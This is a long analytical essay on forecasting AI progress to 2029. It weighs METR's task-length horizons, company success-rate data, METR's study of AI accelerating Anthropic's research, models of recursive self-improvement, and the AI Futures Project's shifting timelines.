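Reliability matters about as much, since the best models' 80% horizon is only about three hours. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. A curve through 16 hours at 50% and three hours at 80% reaches 99% at about four minutes, though this is only a rough guide. METR expects horizons at high success rates to follow a similar trend, so the table extends each of these starting values to the end of 2029.

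| Horizon | March 2026 | December 2029, doubling every 4 months | December 2029, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 50% success | 16 hours | 39,000 hours (19 years) | 1,400 hours (8 months) |
| Software, 80% success | 3 hours | 7,300 hours (3.5 years) | 260 hours (6 weeks) |
| Software, 99% success | 4 minutes | 150 hours (4 weeks) | 5 hours |
| Work with a horizon 1,000 times shorter, 50% success | 1 minute | 39 hours (1 week) | 1.4 hours |

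If the faster trend holds, AI would complete many ordinary tasks by 2030, even in the occupations where it is far behind. If the slower trend holds, in those occupations it would still fail half of the tasks that take a person an hour and a half. Passing METR's tests also only requires meeting a fixed standard, while superintelligence as defined here requires AI to do the work better than people.

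Real work is also messier than METR's tests. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that the tasks involve no other people or AI agents and rarely require economical use of a limited resource or penalise mistakes. He also criticises METR for basing its human completion times on a small, unrepresentative group of people, and concludes that the benchmark "tells us almost nothing" about whether AI will soon replace many knowledge workers.

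That criticism is too strong when applied to the trend, since METR gives successive models similar tasks and the growth rate holds up under most changes to the human completion times. But it is a reasonable objection to treating a horizon as a measure of how much of a job AI can do. In METR's original study, agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests, which code can pass even if nobody would want to use it.

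The comparison with people also makes the AI look more capable than it would against experienced staff. METR's professionals come to each task without background knowledge, as a new employee or freelancer would. Someone who has worked on the same project for years may finish far sooner, so a task that METR counts as eight hours long can take that person much less than a day.

### Data from inside OpenAI and Google

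Until September 2026, outsiders could only guess how large these differences were. OpenAI then published monthly success rates for AI agents on its own research tasks, sorted by task length, and Google DeepMind released a similar chart with Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic has been less open. It redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

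In November, the technology writer Ramez Naam used the company data to argue in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the famous charts badly mislead people about current AI and its growth. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's because he allows for ambiguous or impossible requests and for errors in the agents' tools.

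He then estimates what METR's trend would predict for the same models. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number, rises by about five points for each doubling of the 80% horizon, so forecasters can use it to estimate horizons for models that METR hasn't measured. The estimated horizons are 33 times as long as the real horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google.

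The 33-fold gap is smaller than it looks. Naam notes that an expert may work up to ten times faster than METR's professionals, so the same task can count as much shorter inside OpenAI. That could leave only a factor of about three to be explained by the messiness of tasks and other differences. The benchmark figure is also extrapolated from index scores. Even if the whole gap is real, it is only about five doublings, a delay of 20 months on the four-month trend or nearly three years on the seven-month one. Naam's claim about growth matters more for 2029. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

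OpenAI's figures support this only in part. *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's November report, estimates that success on tasks needing two to four hours of human work rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks needing four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents in October did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than agents in March had done on tasks half as long. At these success rates, the length of tasks agents could complete more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as METR's long-run trend.

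A curve like METR's shows how both claims can be true. If each group of tasks sits at the middle of its range (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours), the 50% horizon rose from about 51 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, doubling every 19 months. The 80% estimate extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those it is based on, so its close match with Naam's 16 minutes may be partly luck. But it agrees with his claim that reliability is improving much more slowly than the ability to sometimes finish long tasks.

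Some failures probably have little to do with task length. If 15% of requests were impossible, AI could never succeed more than 85% of the time, and its 80% horizon would stay short however capable it became. Naam's adjustment tries to remove such cases, and he says its uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions. Failures on ambiguous requests are harder to excuse, because a good employee would ask what the boss meant. OpenAI's headline figures also don't show how often a researcher would have succeeded at the same tasks, which we would need to know to judge whether AI meets the 90% threshold.

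Success also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those for launching them, and 25% of those for writing code to run finished models. All of this is computer work at an AI company, where agents presumably have better support than at most employers. Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't show whether growth there has been fast or slow.

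If OpenAI's 50% horizon keeps doubling every five months, it will exceed 400 hours, or about ten working weeks, by December 2029. If its 80% horizon keeps doubling every 19 months, it will be just over an hour by the same date. Such an AI could finish some projects that take people months, but an employer would still have to check its work on tasks that take an afternoon.

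## METR's study of how far AI speeds up AI research at Anthropic

Extending METR's time horizons to 2029 at a constant growth rate assumes that AI research keeps its current pace. The pace could rise, because AI research is mostly computer work and AI companies now use their own models for much of it. Better models could speed up the research, which would then produce better models sooner. This feedback loop is called recursive self-improvement, although some researchers reserve the term for AI that develops its successor without any human help.

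On 5 November 2026, METR published an 11-week study of how much AI speeds up AI research at Anthropic. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, mostly because of AI. It is harder to tell whether the speed-up will keep growing, and that question matters more for 2029.

### What METR found

METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's list of what they saw, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute in each area, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, counts of code changes, and documents on research that AI had done autonomously. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic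 is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

The main evidence that METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 in the system card for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Three of these finished training between July and October, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports.

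Taking all the evidence together, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. It wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the index's because it reflects METR's overall judgement, including doubts that a statistical interval can't capture.

Even a constant doubling of the pace of progress would matter for the forecast. If it applied to all kinds of work at all the leading companies, the 38 months between the study and the deadline would bring as much progress as the old pace would have brought by March 2033. At 1.3 times the old pace, the equivalent date is December 2030, and at three times it is spring 2036. All three dates are earlier than 2042, the year by which AI Impacts' respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance. But 2033 is close to Scott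 Alexander's median date of 2034 for AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it, but can't explain why it has lasted. METR's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that Anthropic's use of AI now accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

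Because speed-ups multiply, a doubling splits naturally by exponents into 2^0.8, or about 1.7, from AI and 2^0.2, or about 1.15, from everything else. On this calculation, Anthropic's research would be advancing about 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI. AI's part is about 1.2 if the total speed-up is only 1.3, and about 2.4 if the total is 3.

Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%. The rest is mainly testimony and timing. One researcher told METR that staff had found promising directions "entirely because people can spam 10 ideas at Claude" and see which work. The speed-up also began around when Claude became able to write code for hours on its own. This timing suggests that Claude may have contributed, but other things can also change the pace. In April 2026, Epoch AI attributed the broader acceleration in AI progress to reasoning models.

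Staff told METR that AI helps mainly as an assistant to human researchers, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more.

### Why the estimate could be wrong

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. Even people who saw the evidence thought much of it could be interpreted in several ways, and members of METR's team disagreed about it.

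Toby Ord has an alternative explanation for the index scores. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that, Ord estimates a speed-up of only about 1.4, according to Rodriguez. Ord's figure is just below METR's 95% interval, but that doesn't rule it out, because the interval is based on the assumption that the scores reflect a steeper trend and not a jump. If Ord is right and AI still accounts for 80% of the speed-up, the speed-up from AI alone is only about 1.3.

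Thezvi argues that the unreleased models are evidence against a one-off jump, because scores kept rising quickly after Mythos. That evidence covers only a few months. METR also repeated its analysis using other statistical methods, using other benchmarks and leaving out some models, and nearly every version gave a figure of around two. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies to Ord that the scores aren't METR's main reason for its conclusion. Outsiders can't judge the main reasons, because Anthropic removed them.

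The speed-up also looks smaller when one compares Anthropic's models with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or may have tuned its models to the tests less than its rivals did. If it was catching up, the world's best AI, on which the 90% threshold depends, hasn't accelerated as much as Anthropic's has. METR adds that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the result when he tested it with public data, but the test convinced him.

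AECI focuses on tasks with easily checked answers, and AI has improved faster on these than on ordinary work. This is the most important weakness for judging the 90% threshold. METR says it is even less sure how far the acceleration extends to broader, less clearly specified tasks.

The figure could also be too low. Some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and METR thinks AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects. For instance, AI's scores on maths tests haven't accelerated much, even as AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

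### Anthropic's response

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed of progress "in the coming weeks" and say where the company stood relative to its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety commitments. The analysis does not seem to have appeared by the start of December.

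Anthropic's policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company meets if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic reported a speed-up of less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold already.

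On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the company based this on its overall pace and on what it expects from future models, not on what it has seen current ones do. On 9 November, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said that the model probably didn't meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the system card covered only one model.

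### The companies' own measures

Anthropic also tracks how much of its AI research is done by AI, using an R&D Automation Index that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous AI). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. The share of work at this level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. No area had reached AL5.

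Almost any extrapolation can fit two figures. The share would reach 100% in early 2028 if it kept gaining 25 percentage points every six months, but it would pass 90% in early 2027 if its odds kept multiplying at the same rate. Benjamin Todd's estimate, quoted by Thezvi, falls in between. He expects Claude to lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and nearly automate it fully by the end of that year. But the last tasks to automate may be the hardest, and a task that AI leads under supervision still takes some human time.

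Other measures give larger numbers but are harder to interpret. In a report on AI that builds itself, Anthropic says that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Kwa (2026) calculates that this implies coding agents alone make researchers more than twice as fast, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. He notes that some of his METR colleagues disagree. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

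METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, and its earlier work supports this. In May, METR (2026) criticised a similar survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and the framing of its questions. In February, METR (2026) described an experiment in which some software developers reported very large gains from AI, but the measured effect among the 47 new recruits was only about 4%, too small to distinguish from zero. However, METR thought the experiment probably missed the developers and tasks that gained most from AI.

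METR's study covers only Anthropic, so outsiders know less about the speed-up at OpenAI, which aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028. Besides the monthly success rates on its own research tasks, OpenAI has published how its pretraining perplexity has improved over time and has called on others to do the same, thezvi reports in *AI #196*. Perplexity, another way of expressing loss, can show whether pretraining is improving faster, but not whether AI is the reason.

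### When feedback accelerates and when it fades

AI that helps to improve AI doesn't necessarily cause runaway progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the best available account of when it would. The paper measures algorithms by their efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. For example, the compute needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

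Two loops connect today's algorithms to tomorrow's. In the first, existing algorithms directly affect how easy it is to find new improvements. In the second, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds more improvements. With the number of human researchers and the amount of compute held fixed, progress accelerates by itself if

a + b × c > 1

Here a is the percentage by which the flow of improvements changes when algorithms are already 1% more efficient, with AI's ability unchanged. The second loop consists of b, the percentage gain in AI's ability from algorithms that are 1% more efficient, and c, the percentage gain in the flow of improvements from AI that is 1% more capable. If the total is exactly 1, efficiency grows exponentially at a constant rate. If it is below 1, growth slows unless people add more researchers or compute. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors,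 a is well below 1 because good ideas become harder to find, so the second loop has to make up the difference for the total to reach 1.

If a is 0.5, b is 0.8 and c is 0.5, the total is 0.9, and progress gradually fades. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and c rises to 0.8, the total rises to 1.14, and progress accelerates.

Progress can still accelerate slowly. If the total, E, stays constant, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1−E) times as long as the one before. With E at 1.14, that ratio, r, is about 0.91. The table shows what different values of r imply if the first doubling of capability starts in November 2026 and takes 12 months. When r is below 1, infinitely many doublings fit into 12 / (1 − r) months.

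| Each doubling's length relative to the last (r) | Time until the series ends | Doublings completed by the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 30 months (May 2029) | unlimited |
| 0.7 | 40 months (March 2030) | 8 |
| 0.91 | 133 months (December 2037) | 3 |
| 1 | never | 3 |
| 1.2 | never | 2 |

The series ends before 2030 only if the ratio is below about 0.68, or E is above about 1.55, which is far more than self-sustaining acceleration requires. If the first doubling is instead the year METR studied, from October 2025 to October 2026, every end point moves 13 months earlier, and the series with a ratio of 0.7 ends in February 2029.

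A finite end point is an idealization. At a ratio of 0.6, the fifth doubling would take less than seven weeks, which is shorter than a typical two-month training run, and the twentieth would take about half an hour. Something would slow the doublings long before that. Any fixed delay in each round would remove the end point. For example, Anthropic now keeps a new frontier model out of capabilities research for 14 days, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Realistically, progress would be very fast until it met some other limit.

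AI could pass the 90% threshold without reaching such a point, because the threshold requires only a finite level of ability. At a ratio of 0.7, the series ends after the deadline, but by then eight doublings would already have made AI 256 times as capable on the chosen scale. Nobody knows how many doublings the threshold requires. If two are enough, AI could pass it by 2030 even if progress slows.

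### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the study, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers themselves. She uses three steps to estimate that speed-up at around tenfold.

First, progress comes from both compute and algorithms. Since compute hasn't started growing faster, algorithms must account for all of the extra progress. If they supplied half of the earlier progress, they now have to advance three times as fast as before, and if they supplied two thirds, 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the total and about AI's share of it.

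The second step accounts for the compute researchers need to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that the rate of discovery depends equally on labour and on compute for experiments, and she uses a simple formula in which the rate is proportional to the square root of their product. Under this formula, making discoveries two to three times as fast with the same compute takes four to nine times as much labour.

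Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after a year at the higher pace the labour speed-up has to be even larger. Cotra suggests a factor of about ten, and notes that this is close to the 12 that staff reported. METR's low trust in those polls weakens the support this match provides. Her result also depends heavily on the estimate of how much overall progress has sped up. If that factor is only 1.4, as Ord estimates, the first two steps give a labour speed-up of about three instead of four to nine.

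Cotra writes that if this speed-up compounds as models improve, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year", or by November 2027. AI would presumably pass the lower threshold of superiority at 90% of economically valuable tasks sooner, at least for remote work.

Her date roughly follows from METR's headline figure. Before October 2025, Anthropic took 24 months to make a certain amount of progress, and afterwards it made the same amount in 12. If each equal step takes half as long as the one before, the next ones take six months, three months and so on, and the series ends in October 2027. But the ratio of one half comes from a single comparison between two periods, and small changes to it move the date a lot. If only AI's part of the speed-up, a factor of 1.7, repeats at each step, the series ends in early 2028. With Ord's figure of 1.4 for the whole speed-up, and AI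 again responsible for 80% of it, the series ends in late 2031.

The study persuaded some experts to expect superintelligence sooner. But one doubling, even if real, doesn't establish that a second will follow in half the time.

### Limits from compute, experiments and the kind of task

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether AI speeds up AI research enough for the feedback to sustain itself. They calculate that, for this to happen, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. From what companies' engineers reported, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Ramez Naam's figure is five index points for each doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that figure, research productivity would have to double every time the horizon doubles, but at 9% a point it rises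 by only about 54%.

This doesn't contradict METR's finding, which appeared seven weeks later. The 15% condition is a test of whether progress would keep accelerating if the supply of researchers and compute stopped growing. Anthropic's compute was growing, so AI could have doubled the pace of progress there without making progress self-sustaining. Progress would then settle at a higher pace instead of accelerating indefinitely. Cunningham and colleagues call their estimate a rough calculation and say the gain per point has been increasing lately. They don't rule out AI research meeting the condition soon.

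They also explain why feedback that starts strong might weaken. AI may be unable to do some parts of research, such as choosing which problems are worth pursuing, and progress would then depend on how fast people could do them. Experiments could be a tighter limit. Cotra's formula assumes that extra labour can always make up for scarce experiments. But if half of all research time is spent waiting for results, research would go only twice as fast even if AI reduced the time for everything else to zero. AI could help by choosing better experiments or making them cheaper, so the true limit is probably somewhere between these two cases.

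AI agents that do research need computing power too. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Business Today. Chips that run agents can't run experiments or train the next model at the same time. Past improvements in algorithms have also depended on growing compute, and shortages of electricity or money could slow that growth before 2030.

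METR found no evidence that algorithms, compute, experiments or data would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. The 12 months also cover less than a third of the time left before 2030.

Even strong feedback might not carry over to most paid work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimizing AI research benchmarks, from the broad ones the economy needs. AI research suits AI unusually well because much of it is code and a program can score many of the results. AI could therefore become superhuman at improving algorithms while remaining mediocre at negotiating contracts or nursing patients.

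Better algorithms might narrow the difference by letting models learn from fewer examples. That would help most in occupations where data are scarce, including physical ones. But physical work also requires robots, and speeding up research done on computers doesn't speed up building and testing them as much.

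## The AI Futures Project's forecasts from AI 2027 to November 2026

METR's study of Anthropic led the AI Futures Project, a small research group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024, to bring its forecasts sharply forward. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that AI will probably be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially. In January, press reports had put the group's date for superintelligence at 2034.

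### AC, SAR and TED-AI

The group forecasts several milestones, which press reports sometimes confuse. One is the Automated Coder (AC), an AI that the leading AI company would keep over its human software engineers if it had to give up one or the other. People could still be better than an AC at some coding tasks.

Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is defined by a similar test for research. A company has an SAR if it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, an SAR must do all the programming for a frontier project and match a top research team's judgement in choosing directions, designing experiments and interpreting results.

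The AI Futures Project uses the name Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) for a system that matches or beats the leading human experts at nearly all mental tasks. The group reserves "superintelligence" for AI that is much better than the best humans at those tasks.

TED-AI comes closest to the 90% threshold. If only remote work counts, TED-AI exceeds the threshold, because it has to match the best experts rather than typical workers, and at virtually all tasks rather than 90% of them. AI could therefore pass that version of the threshold some time before TED-AI arrives. If all paid work counts, TED-AI would not be enough without capable robots, because its definition leaves out physical work. AC and SAR cover only one industry's work, and they matter to the threshold mainly because of what such an AI could then develop.

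### How the model works

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates progress in AI research. Its main variable is effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. In the August 2026 version, every tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index then stood at 161 and was rising by 15 points a year.

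Forecasters first have to estimate how much effective compute AC requires. The original model based this on METR's time horizons. Each forecaster chose the horizon an AC would need, and the model calculated when AI would reach it. But nobody knows which horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite one does. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added coding uplift and revenue as two other ways to set the requirement.

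Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the simplest version of the method tracks uplift minus 1 and assumes that it doubles at regular intervals. The time until AC is then

t = d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were 2 for current uplift (u), 20 for the uplift at which AI counts as AC (U), and five months for the doubling time (d). With these values, AC would arrive after about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, in May 2028.

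The result depends heavily on u, which nobody has measured well. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of METR's experiment with developers, as roughly a lower bound. With that value and the same doubling time, AC would arrive in spring 2030. In April, Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4, which would move AC's arrival to September 2027.

The doubling time is also uncertain. The staff surveys showed uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the first figure is a median for heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. After allowing for an unusually strong model in the second survey, the group calculated a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used five months, partly to defer to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

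The revenue method uses the leading AI company's annualised revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 ECI points. A forecaster who guesses what the company would earn at AC can then estimate the ECI score that AC requires. However, revenue also depends on companies' margins and on how much computing power they use to serve customers.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. But he chose the inputs to all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have unconsciously picked inputs that fit their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he chose his own inputs.

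After AC, coding limits research less, and progress depends more on "research taste", the judgement needed to choose good experiments and learn from them. The model extrapolates how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows. In August, the forecasters' median estimates put the value of a top researcher's taste at about four times that of a typical researcher's. An AI that can do all the coding and has the taste of the best researchers is roughly an SAR.

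The model treats the transition from SAR to TED-AI as a feedback loop. AIs that do research find better algorithms, which raise effective compute and so produce AIs that are better at research. Since August, the model has also included the time needed to train a new AI before better algorithms take effect, which makes a very fast transition less likely.

The forecasters then adjust the results by hand. Lifland shortens the transition because AI could also speed up chip design and production, which the model doesn't include. Brendan Halstead, another forecaster, caps the time from AC to TED-AI at two, five or ten years in three quarters of his simulations. In a quarter of them, he also sets a minimum of six months, in case research has an unavoidable delay that isn't in the model.

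This last stage has the least evidence, since nobody has observed an SAR. The forecast for it also depends on skill at AI research carrying over to law, medicine and management, where answers are harder to check. The model accounts for data only indirectly, by assuming that data improves in proportion to algorithms. Lifland suspects that modelling data properly would make his dates a little later.

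### How the forecasts moved

The table gives each forecaster's median, the date by which he thinks the milestone has a 50% chance of having arrived.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | – | – |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder (slightly harder than AC) | – | 2030 | – |
| Turn of 2025 to 2026 | AC | late 2029 | early 2032 | – |
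| April 2026 | AC | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| November 2026 | SAR (harder than AC) | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

The project's first forecasts accompanied *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story of how a fictional company, OpenBrain, might automate its own research. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI in the story passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were later because AI could arrive decades after 2027 and only a couple of years before it.

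A detailed story is also less likely than its general outline. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the AIs adopt in the scenario.

At the end of 2025, the group replaced its model, and the new one put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one had. Much of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The forecasters' own dates moved less than the model's, because Lifland had already placed the superhuman coder in 2030 when the old model gave December 2028.

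Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian, gave the new dates as the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) later reported that the group expected AGI between 2029 and 2032. Those years match Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AC, so Observer probably confused AC with AGI, which is a much harder milestone.

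In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved its authors' forecasts about a year and a half earlier. METR had enlarged its set of tasks, and horizons had continued to grow at the faster rate seen since 2024 in newly tested models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought AC would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

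A simple calculation shows how much each change matters. If the 80% horizon starts at three hours in March 2026 and a working year has 2,000 hours, reaching three years takes about 11 doublings. That would take until March 2031 at the old pace and November 2029 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one year brings the date forward to spring 2029. The faster measured growth therefore accounts for about 16 months of the shift, and the lower requirement, which rests on Kokotajlo's impression of one model, accounts for another six. His medians were earlier than these dates, presumably because his model lets growth accelerate.

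Lifland's August changes were smaller than Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo mostly followed his model but moved its date a month earlier because events seemed close to the *AI 2027* scenario. Halstead, publishing his first forecast, lowered his model's 70% chance of AC by January 2030 to 60% because the model seemed overconfident.

In the August forecasts, Kokotajlo gave AC just under a 90% chance of arriving by 2030, Halstead 60% and Lifland 50%. TED-AI is harder to achieve, so its chances had to be lower.

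### What changed in November

Lifland and colleagues used METR's figures for Anthropic's overall speed-up, about two, and AI's share of it, perhaps 80%, to conclude that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. When they reproduced the *AI 2027* scenario in their model, it reached that speed in about April 2027, according to 凤凰网. Actual progress therefore seemed to be five months ahead of the scenario. If the rest of the scenario also came five months early, superintelligence would arrive around autumn 2027.

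The group then estimated the date of SAR in several ways:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growing gain in research speed per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | late 2027 |
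| Extending staff's reports of their own productivity | mid-2028 |

A toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson also gives 2027, but only if improvements in software can keep accelerating by themselves.

Most of these dates are within a year of each other, but the methods aren't independent. At least three depend on data from Anthropic, and two use staff's estimates of their own productivity, which METR considers very weak evidence. The straight-line methods could also give dates that are too late, because they leave out further speed-up from automation.

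February 2027 is the least reliable date in the table. Under Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of the August models, a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November had less than a 4% chance. Requiring simulations to match that speed-up therefore discards almost all of them. In the typical remaining simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the date moved later.

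When something happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, it may be a rare event, or the model or the measurement may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for mistakes in their earlier model but changed their forecast before reaching firm conclusions about what was wrong with it. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought it very unlikely that any would undermine the main result.

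To move from 4% to 50%, a forecaster must consider METR's findings about 24 times as likely if the speed-up is at least 1.7 as if it is lower. That is a large change to base on a public report that leaves out most of its best evidence, and METR itself wouldn't have been surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3. But the forecasters also had other evidence, and their personal views may have been less confident than the model's forecast.

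The 35–65% chance of a TED-AI before 2028 is also a minimum for the chance before 2030. If the chance of arrival stayed the same every month from November 2026, 35% by the end of 2027 would become about 69% by the end of 2029, and 65% would become about 94%. These extrapolations are probably too high, because if 2027 passed without a TED-AI, that would be evidence that progress was slower than the group thought. The group's forecasts also assume that companies won't slow down, and a slowdown would make arrival before 2030 less likely.

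### How well AI 2027 has held up

Because the scenario gives dates and numbers, the group can compare the speed of actual progress with the speed it predicted. In early 2026, progress was at about 65% of the predicted speed. By August, it was at 70–90%, depending on which measures the group included and how it combined them.

The AI Futures Project calculates that AC would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's speed and in early 2028 at 60%. Both dates are consistent with the scenario placing AC about 20 months after its publication, since those months would stretch to 27 at 75% speed and 33 at 60%. The method assumes the remaining steps will be late by the same proportion as the earlier ones. But the later steps depend on AI speeding up research, and that speedup had hardly begun when the group started grading the scenario.

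Second Thoughts, a blog that examined the first grading, pointed out that the 65% figure mainly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. The boost that AI gives to research had reached only 17% of the prediction, a serious shortfall because that boost drives the scenario's rapid progress in 2027. The AI Futures Project replied that AI companies' revenue, which had been at 80% of the prediction, had since overtaken it. The group also attributes part of the shortfall in research speed to having lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario began.

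If METR is right, AI's effect on the pace of progress was ahead of the prediction by November, after earlier being far behind it. The earlier measure covered work on software, while METR's covers overall progress. Even so, such a large reversal within a year suggests that nobody can yet measure this effect well enough to forecast from it with confidence.

The scenario was clearly wrong in other areas. It predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the group sees no sign of this. It also described OpenBrain as better protected against skilled criminals and disgruntled employees than Anthropic or OpenAI seems to be. But it predicted that Chinese models would be about six months behind the best American ones, which is close to the gap of about seven months that the ECI suggests.

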